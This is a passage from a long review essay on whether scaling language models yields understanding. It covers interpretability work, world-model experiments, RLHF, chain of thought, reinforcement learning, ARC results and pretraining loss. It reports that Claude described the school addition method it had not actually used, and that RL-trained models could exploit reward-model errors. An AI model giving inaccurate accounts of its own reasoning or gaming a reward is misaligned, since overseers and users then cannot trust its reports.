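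Anthropic also found that Claude chose rhymes in advance. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" were active before Claude had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed those units, the line ended in "habit" instead. So a system that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead.

In a medical example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain below the ribs, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and Claude had to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision. The diagram showed that the symptoms activated units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated units for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia units, Claude asked about loss of appetite, which fits a disease of the bile ducts. This is good evidence that Claude used the diagnosis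 in this case, rather than only associating words that often occur together, but not much evidence of how it would handle other diseases.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was around 92, and the other worked out from the last digits that it ended in 5. Only 95 fits both. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which it had not used. Text contains many explanations of how to add, so a model can learn to give the explanation separately from learning to do the sum, and its account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

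### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found no tidy procedure for arithmetic. In their example, 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling within a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, but their small contributions together make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the models' arithmetic performance, and 91 per cent of these matched a simple pattern.

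Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a collection of narrow rules, rather than by memorising sums or following an algorithm. Such rules work only for the numbers they cover, while carrying digits works for numbers of any length. This could explain why GPT-3 did well with three digits and badly with five. But Llama 3 receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input does not directly show the digits it would need to line up in columns.

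A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which Queloz and Beckmann summarise, found a much more general method in a closely related model, Llama 3.1. The same 28 neurons add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model calculates 8 + 6 and later turns 14 into February. Like the network that learned modular addition, it places numbers on several circles, which in this model have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions.

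The two findings are more similar than they seem. A position on the circle of 10 gives only the last digit of a sum, which makes it a rule of thumb, but several circles together can determine the answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that finding a rule of thumb in a model doesn't prove that the model lacks a sound method, because the rule may be part of one. This is clearly the case when Claude adds 36 and 59. Each of Llama 3's rules works only over a limited range of numbers, so whether they form a sound method depends on how wide a range they cover together.

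### Taxi routes and the map behind them

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network that gives good directions must have learned the street map. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists giving the start, the destination and each move, such as N, NW or E, and trained networks to predict the next move. One network was trained on the shortest routes between pick-up and drop-off points. For new trips, 97 per cent of the routes it produced were the shortest possible, and its predicted moves were almost always legal.

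Legal moves are weak evidence, however. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. The team therefore used a stricter test, which checked whether a network recognised that two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, must allow the same onward routes. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10 per cent, and one trained on random wandering through the streets scored 50 per cent. The researchers then drew the map implied by the second network's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

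They also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones to imitate detours. The table shows the share of trips on which the route stayed valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The same happened in Othello, where the network trained on random games coped with forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most positions the rules allow, so their games contain less information about the rules. Large language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved all the team's seating puzzles when the clues fixed everyone's place, but scored only 21 per cent on recognising that two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open.

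Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the activations of the network trained on wandering and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and in 89 per cent of cases they could use a probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to. When they changed the taxi's recorded position to a corner next to its destination, the network usually made the correct move for that corner.

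The network failed when it lost track of its position on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. On unusually long trips, the signal for the current intersection weakens until another intersection's pattern is stronger, and the network may then make a move that is legal only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent, a modest gain that supports their explanation.

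Their result corrects the earlier conclusion about this network but not about the one trained on shortest routes. That network finds the shortest route almost every time, but the same methods could reliably identify only 13 per cent of the intersections in it, so it has hardly any map.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planets until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them by a force F that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

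F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the team trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used the law should have learned this from a few examples, but this one did badly. Formulas fitted to its predictions were nonsense, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The test may have been partly unfair, because a network that sees only positions has little chance of learning a planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own path. But that does not explain why the network also failed to find how force depends on distance.

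Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The network had 7,000 tokens for each coordinate and started with no information about which ones were neighbours. It learned their order only roughly, so it could not measure distances well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. When this network was given the last 100 positions, it represented the orbit as Kepler did, as an ellipse, and a probe could read the ellipse's size and shape from it almost perfectly. A precise representation of Newton's force appeared only when the input was limited to the last two positions.

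The network that fitted ellipses, the shallower theory, made better predictions. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction requires deeper understanding. But the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so their orbits really were ellipses, and the training did not reward a network for discovering a force. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

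### Partial models of a subject

The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible, because training rewards a network only for distinctions that help it predict its training data. A network trained only on efficient routes needs to know the usual way from one place to another, while one trained on aimless routes has to know every street. The first can do well on the usual routes and still fail when a street is closed. Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello network to report the board. When it got some squares wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. Partial models like these would also explain why language models scored between pure memorisation and full skill on altered problems.

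The argument for scaling depends on larger models having better procedures, not just more rules of thumb. Queloz and Beckmann collect three reasons to expect this. First, training is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution in a wider network, because it has more directions in which to improve. Second, simple solutions work over a broad range of parameter values, and their share of all possible solutions grows with the number of parameters. Third, a larger network has room for procedures that only rare tasks require, which a small network leaves out in favour of those for common tasks. This last idea, from a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, would help with the problem that careful reasoning only occasionally lowers the loss.

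Measurements on small networks give less support. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks trained on wandering routes, one about four times as wide as the other. Both represented the intersections almost perfectly, but the narrower one lost its place a third as often. The choice of training routes mattered far more than size. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, Liu and colleagues found that more data helped a network learn the order of its tokens, while representing each token with a longer list of numbers soon stopped helping. But each of these networks had only one task. A large language model may gain from sharing procedures between tasks, as Llama 3.1 does with months and sums.

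### What would justify speaking of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann propose defining understanding in terms of "sound circuitry". This is internal machinery whose parts correspond to the parts of a subject that matter for a task, and which would reliably give right answers if the model used it properly. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has such machinery, the case activates the machinery, the model applies it correctly, and the machinery determines the answer. The taxi network trained on wandering has a good map and uses it, but often fails to apply it correctly on long trips.

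Other models contain a reliable mechanism that does not always control their output. Researchers found mechanisms in language models that correctly determine whether an argument is valid from its form alone. When the premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions", other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh them. In a study of balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. A model can also perform well without a sound mechanism. A version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews well relied partly on the actors' names, and changing a name often reversed its classification.

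The definition makes understanding a matter of degree and ties it to a task and a range of cases. It is closest to the view that understanding means having an internal model of the subject. Because it does not require grounding, people who think understanding needs a body or consciousness will not accept it.

Queloz and Beckmann also raise a practical objection themselves, that the leading models are too complex to reverse-engineer completely. They answer that evidence about one type of task is often enough. But a model may have several ways of doing the same task. In a 2026 study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, and found multiple sets with little overlap. A developer who had checked one set could not assume that the model would use it for the next answer.

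Vafa and colleagues doubt that internal evidence is reliable. A probe may find several descriptions of the world in the same activations without showing which one the model uses, and what researchers find inside may not reflect how the model behaves on new data. Editing the activations, as in the Othello work, shows which description the model uses, but researchers still need to test the model in new conditions to see whether its behavior matches what they found.

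The proposal could also excuse too much, since its supporters can attribute any failure to good machinery that the model used badly. A model that often misuses good machinery is still unreliable. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this by separating how deep a model's understanding is from how much it controls the model's behaviour. Researchers who claim that a model has deep understanding but often fails to use it should have to find the machinery and show that the model does better when they help it use that machinery. Beckmann and colleagues did this for the taxi network, but most claims that a language model "really" understands something it gets wrong have no such support.

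## What produced the gains since GPT-3

Developers usually change several things between one model and the next, so comparing GPT-3 with a system from 2026 cannot show which changes mattered. The best evidence of how much progress came from more text and larger networks, and how much from methods that GPT-3 lacked, is a few experiments and releases that changed mainly one thing.

### Answers that people prefer

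A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. In 2022 OpenAI corrected this in InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Training fits the scores so that

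chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, a rater should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point difference, that rises to 88 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, and the training software makes high-scoring ones more likely. The software also penalizes the language model for moving too far from the original model's predictions, because otherwise it would learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

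*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that raters preferred a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to the original, which was over 100 times larger. Training the full-size model this way took less than 2 per cent of the compute used for GPT-3's pretraining. The gain was large, but it came mostly from making better use of what the model had already learned.

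### Why written steps help

GPT-3 runs through its 96 layers once for each token it generates, whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two 20-digit numbers, while a person would take longer over the product.

Consider 3,748 × 534, which is 2,001,432. A model that has to answer immediately must start with the 2, but it can only be sure of that digit once it has worked out nearly everything else. If it has room for working, it can write:

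- 3,748 × 500 = 1,874,000
- 3,748 × 30 = 112,440
- 3,748 × 4 = 14,992

Without the last line, the total would be 1,986,440, which starts with a 1. Once the model has written the three lines, they are part of its input and it only has to add them. Each token of working gives it another run through the layers, so 1,000 tokens allow up to 96,000 layers of calculation in sequence. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products. The model can write more working for longer numbers, even though its number of layers is fixed.

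Theorists have described this limit more exactly using TC0, a class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers. Each gate in these circuits checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. Multiplication is also in TC0, so the theory does not rule out multiplying in one pass, even if trained models have been bad at it.

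A better example for the theory is a ball hidden under one of five cups. The model is given a long list of swaps and must say where the ball ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one. If TC0 excludes such problems, as most theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow lists of every length in one pass. But a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to handle one swap at a time.

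In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The table gives their results for an input of length n, along with the known results for no steps and unlimited steps.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more |
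| Proportional to n | Also anything a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, such as following the cups |
| Polynomial, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that writing out steps lets a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew. These theorems concern somewhat idealised transformers. They prove that suitable parameters exist but don't guarantee that training will find them.

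The limit applies to answering in one pass, and a model trained only on text does not have to answer that way. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to one set of arithmetic word problems raised the accuracy of a descendant of GPT-3 from 18 per cent to 79 per cent, with no change to its parameters. The model had learned this method from the many worked solutions in its training text, but did not use it when it answered directly. Jason Wei and others at Google found that year that written steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

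### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an unusually clean test of what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining. DeepSeek took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any solutions written by people.

For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts. In mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (There was also a reward for using the required layout.) The software then calculated how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

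advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. A habit such as checking a result will appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so over many problems it becomes more common, even though training does not identify which steps were good. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

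On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to make them longer. More parameters or more human text cannot explain the improvement, because neither was added.

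The starting model still mattered. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of its own large model, the Qwen model scored only 47.0 per cent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions by its large reasoning model, it scored 72.6 per cent. This method, called distillation, is one of the main uses of training data written by models.

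Model-generated solutions to mathematics problems can teach a model something new because the checker adds information, allowing developers to discard solutions with wrong answers. Without any selection, errors can accumulate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models repeatedly trained on the unselected output of earlier ones first lost rare cases and eventually produced nonsense.

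### Whether the base model already had the ability

A base model is one that has been through pretraining only. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model could already do. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

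1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts looks incapable of it when given one attempt. Given 256 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 1 to 80 per cent would therefore seem to have created an ability if each model were tested with one attempt, but not if each were tested with 256.

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning. Training had made the usual ways of reaching an answer more reliable and some unusual ones rarer. Distillation, by contrast, let a model solve problems that its base version could not.

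*Spurious Rewards* (2025) supports Yue's view. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded attempts at random, and one Qwen model still improved by 21 percentage points on a mathematics test, compared with 29 when they rewarded right answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the behavior that raised the score must already have been present in the model. Other families of models gained little from random rewards, so conclusions drawn from Qwen may not hold for other models.

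Several studies dispute Yue's conclusion. The answers in the mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore required the working to be right too, and the base models' advantage largely disappeared. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task. The trained model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

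In the most informative experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model what each of several invented functions did to a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then combine more functions than it had seen combined in training. Training it to predict the tokens of correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. If this result holds more widely, trial and error can teach a model to combine skills in ways that imitating text does not.

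Yue's conclusion also depends on the limit placed on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce any answer, and the conclusion would be trivially true. With a limit of a few hundred attempts, the conclusion is no longer trivial, and it was probably true of much of the reinforcement learning done by early 2025. It is harder to believe of the systems that proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, since few people would expect a base model to write such a proof in a few hundred attempts.

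Yue's result supports the scaling hypothesis, though people often cite it to downplay reinforcement learning. If the base model already had the ability, it must have acquired it by predicting text. The studies that found new abilities support the view that text prediction is not enough on its own.

### Three sets of ARC puzzles

ARC, Chollet's test of learning from a few examples, has had three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) use coloured grids. Case and Danger explain that ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that a program can solve by brute force and usually combines two or more hidden rules in each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal.

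| Puzzle set | Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, lower compute setting | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
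| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard software | 81.2% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, made six attempts at each ARC puzzle at its lower compute setting and wrote about 55,000 tokens per attempt. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent. OpenAI had included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training data, and the version released the following April scored only 53 per cent at its medium setting, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score. After four years of larger models and more text, scores had risen by 5 points, whereas reinforcement learning and long chains of thought raised them by around 50 points or more in a few months.

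The later scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two changes for GPT-5.6. The model could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed old material when the conversation grew long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past level one.

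ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the organisers allowed OpenAI's own software. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none". In a game, unlike in an arithmetic question, the player sees the result of every move, and the board stores some of the intermediate results that a chain of thought would otherwise have to record. The score is therefore weak evidence that written reasoning no longer matters.

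In the highest-effort run with that software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra learned each new game quickly, which partly answers the complaint that models need far more experience than people, but the action counts leave out the experience that went into training. ARC Prize accepts that real situations are more open than these games and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

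Tools can also take over part of the work. The model only has to write a request, such as a short program, and the surrounding software carries it out. A long multiplication, for example, takes one line of code. In a separate trial, Astra could run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for fighting and for the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

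The 2026 ARC contest allows an unusually direct comparison with GPT-3, because one system uses a model of almost exactly the same size. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes this system, which scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard without internet access. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. Several copies of the model write and test programs that might explain a puzzle, and another copy revises their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, the system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

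Parameter count therefore cannot explain the difference between GPT-3's zero and this result. Training text might explain some of it, since an earlier Qwen generation was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Frieder attributes the score to many choices working together, not to any single component.

Part of ARC can be solved without language. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about 2,300 times fewer than GPT-3, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call that model generally intelligent, so high scores on ARC are better evidence of generality when they come from a system that also writes essays and proves theorems.

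### More text and larger networks

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people had produced the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. That is a thousand times the amount used to train GPT-3, although the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If trends at the time continued, developers would run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

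OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the most prominent public test of making a model much larger without training it to reason at length. OpenAI called it its largest model and charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Many people found it disappointing. It was clearly better than GPT-4o at recalling facts, scoring 62.5 per cent on SimpleQA against 38.2. On the 2024 mathematics contest it scored 36.7 per cent against GPT-4o's 9.3, but o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

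In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures that help explain the gains. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), compares loss with an index of general capability. The table combines the models' ARC-AGI-1 scores with figures from Kaplan's post, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

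| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | About 10% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 75.7% (December 2024 version) |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well before their later training, yet o3 was far more capable, scoring 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, the best predictor of the three, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better prediction also helped, but less than o3's later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly the same loss.

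OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so these comparisons would suggest that pretraining had run its course only if they stopped in 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Getting there from GPT-4.5's 0.876 would have taken more than five years at the old rate, but takes about nine months at the new one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that improvement has not stopped.

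Marcus wrote in February 2025 that adding data and compute was "no longer bringing the massive returns it once did". That described 2024 fairly well, and OpenAI's curve was nearly flat when he wrote it. But he was wrong if he meant that further pretraining could bring little improvement.

The new curve warrants some caution. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the figures do not show how much better the models predict a novel or a medical record. Kaplan also warns that a developer can change the loss by changing the mixture of training data. More text, a larger network or a better training method can each lower the loss, and the published curve does not separate their effects.

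### Better algorithms and more compute

Anson Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate better methods from greater compute. They first needed a common scale for models that had taken different tests. They assumed that a model with capability C gets a score on a test of difficulty D of

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, software can estimate all the Cs and Ds together, much as a chess rating compares players who have never met. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains the next step, which is to combine capability with the compute used to train each model. If a later model is equally capable but used less compute, the rest must have come from better software.

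Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Over three years, that is equivalent to a 216-fold increase in compute. Their estimate counts anything that gets more capability from the same compute, including better data and reinforcement learning, so the additions described above may account for a good part of the gain.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores rose nearly twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The organisation notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after the estimated change, so other improvements probably contributed.

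Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, now says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his co-author on that study, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, at most about 320 times GPT-3's total. By the 2020 formula for compute, a 320-fold increase lowers the loss by about a quarter, roughly the same step as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Few people in 2020 would have expected one more step of that size to lead from unreliable five-digit addition to software that can do a day's programming.

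A developer who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter could use 10^26 operations to train on about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Developers often use more text than the rule recommends, and good text is scarcer than text in general. Still, the shortage of text that people expected to stop progress by now does not seem to have done so.

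Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods. Some methods also produce large gains only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, whose advantage is much smaller in small models and grows with compute.

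### How much credit each side can take

Reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and better software produced most of the improvement in reasoning between GPT-4o and o3, and nearly all of it on ARC. GPT-4.5 performed worse than much smaller models that had been trained to reason. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" If he meant that only size and text remained to be added, results over the next four years contradicted him.

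In reply, Pachocki describes the newer methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The evidence from DeepSeek supports him, because a larger base model gained more from similar reinforcement learning. So does the success of the prompt "Let's think step by step", which could work only because prediction had already taught the model how to reason in steps. But if most abilities stay out of reach until someone adds reinforcement learning, prediction alone did not deliver what people in 2020 said it would.

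Branwen's broader version of the scaling hypothesis did better. In 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for a while and that "inner-monologue" methods, an early name for chains of thought, would bring striking gains. Under this version, researchers should prefer simple, general methods that improve with more compute, such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But a hypothesis broad enough to include every successful addition goes far beyond making GPT-3 larger.

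The third position was right that prediction needed additions. In 2020, Brown and colleagues named two of the most important, human judgements and reinforcement learning. The position's best-known supporters were less accurate about what the additions would be. The successful ones mostly gave a text predictor room to work through a problem, a way to check its answers, and a record of earlier attempts. They didn't need hand-written rules about the world or a network trained to predict video. Results on ARC give Marcus some support, because the best systems use explicit rules and programs, though a language model writes them.

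The evidence gives the least support to the view that these systems are advanced predictive text and that more data would only make them more fluent. Yue's result is especially hard to reconcile with this view. If reinforcement learning added few new abilities, the base models already had the beginnings of competition mathematics, which they could only have learned by predicting text.

The evidence therefore suggests that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and many of the basic skills, while later training and software combine them and make them reliable. It is less clear how much each contributed to the gains of 2026, because pretraining improved sharply at the same time as everything else. Scores on ARC and hard mathematics for the newest base models, allowed to write out their steps but given no reinforcement learning, would help settle this, but laboratories seldom publish them.

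## Whether the models can analyse material and produce new ideas

The sceptics of 2020 said that more text would never enable a system like GPT-3 to analyse material or to form ideas from understanding. Researchers have since tested both abilities, and the evidence on ideas is now much stronger than the evidence on analysis.

### Summaries that claim too much

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models and found that most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original text, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in most of the 200 middle-aged men who took it. The summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" would be too broad because it leaves out "most" and the patients' age and sex, so a reader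 could apply it to a pregnant woman. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by people to contain such broad claims.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones even though they wrote better, which is close to what the sceptics predicted. But some of the ten models did not have the fault, so it can't be an unavoidable result of predicting text. Press releases and newspapers drop the same qualifications, which makes an overgeneralised summary a likely continuation of "In short, the study found". Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people may prefer a simple finding to a hedged one. The study covers models released up to early 2025 and measures one kind of error. It does not show how well today's models would answer if asked what was wrong with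 the trial.

Reviewing a paper is a harder kind of analysis. A reviewer has to check both that the paper is technically valid and that its result hasn't already been published. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), earlier research found that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

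### Arguments that a program can check

Mathematicians skip steps in their proofs that a trained reader can supply. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean is therefore a demanding form of analysis, because the translator must find every unstated assumption and fill every gap.

In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was "a long way" from taking one of his research papers, filling in the details and verifying the proof. He quotes this in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and adds that he had failed to imagine that models would also be finding the proofs within five years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series about AI and mathematics, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs in the way Fortnow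 had described was changing mathematics.

Some models can trace every assumption in a long proof, while others, a year or so older, could not keep the word "most" in a summary. Age explains part of the difference. Feedback may explain another part, because the proof checker Lean rejects a proof that claims more than it proves, and the model can then try again. An overstated summary goes unnoticed unless a reader compares it with the original.

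### Whole projects

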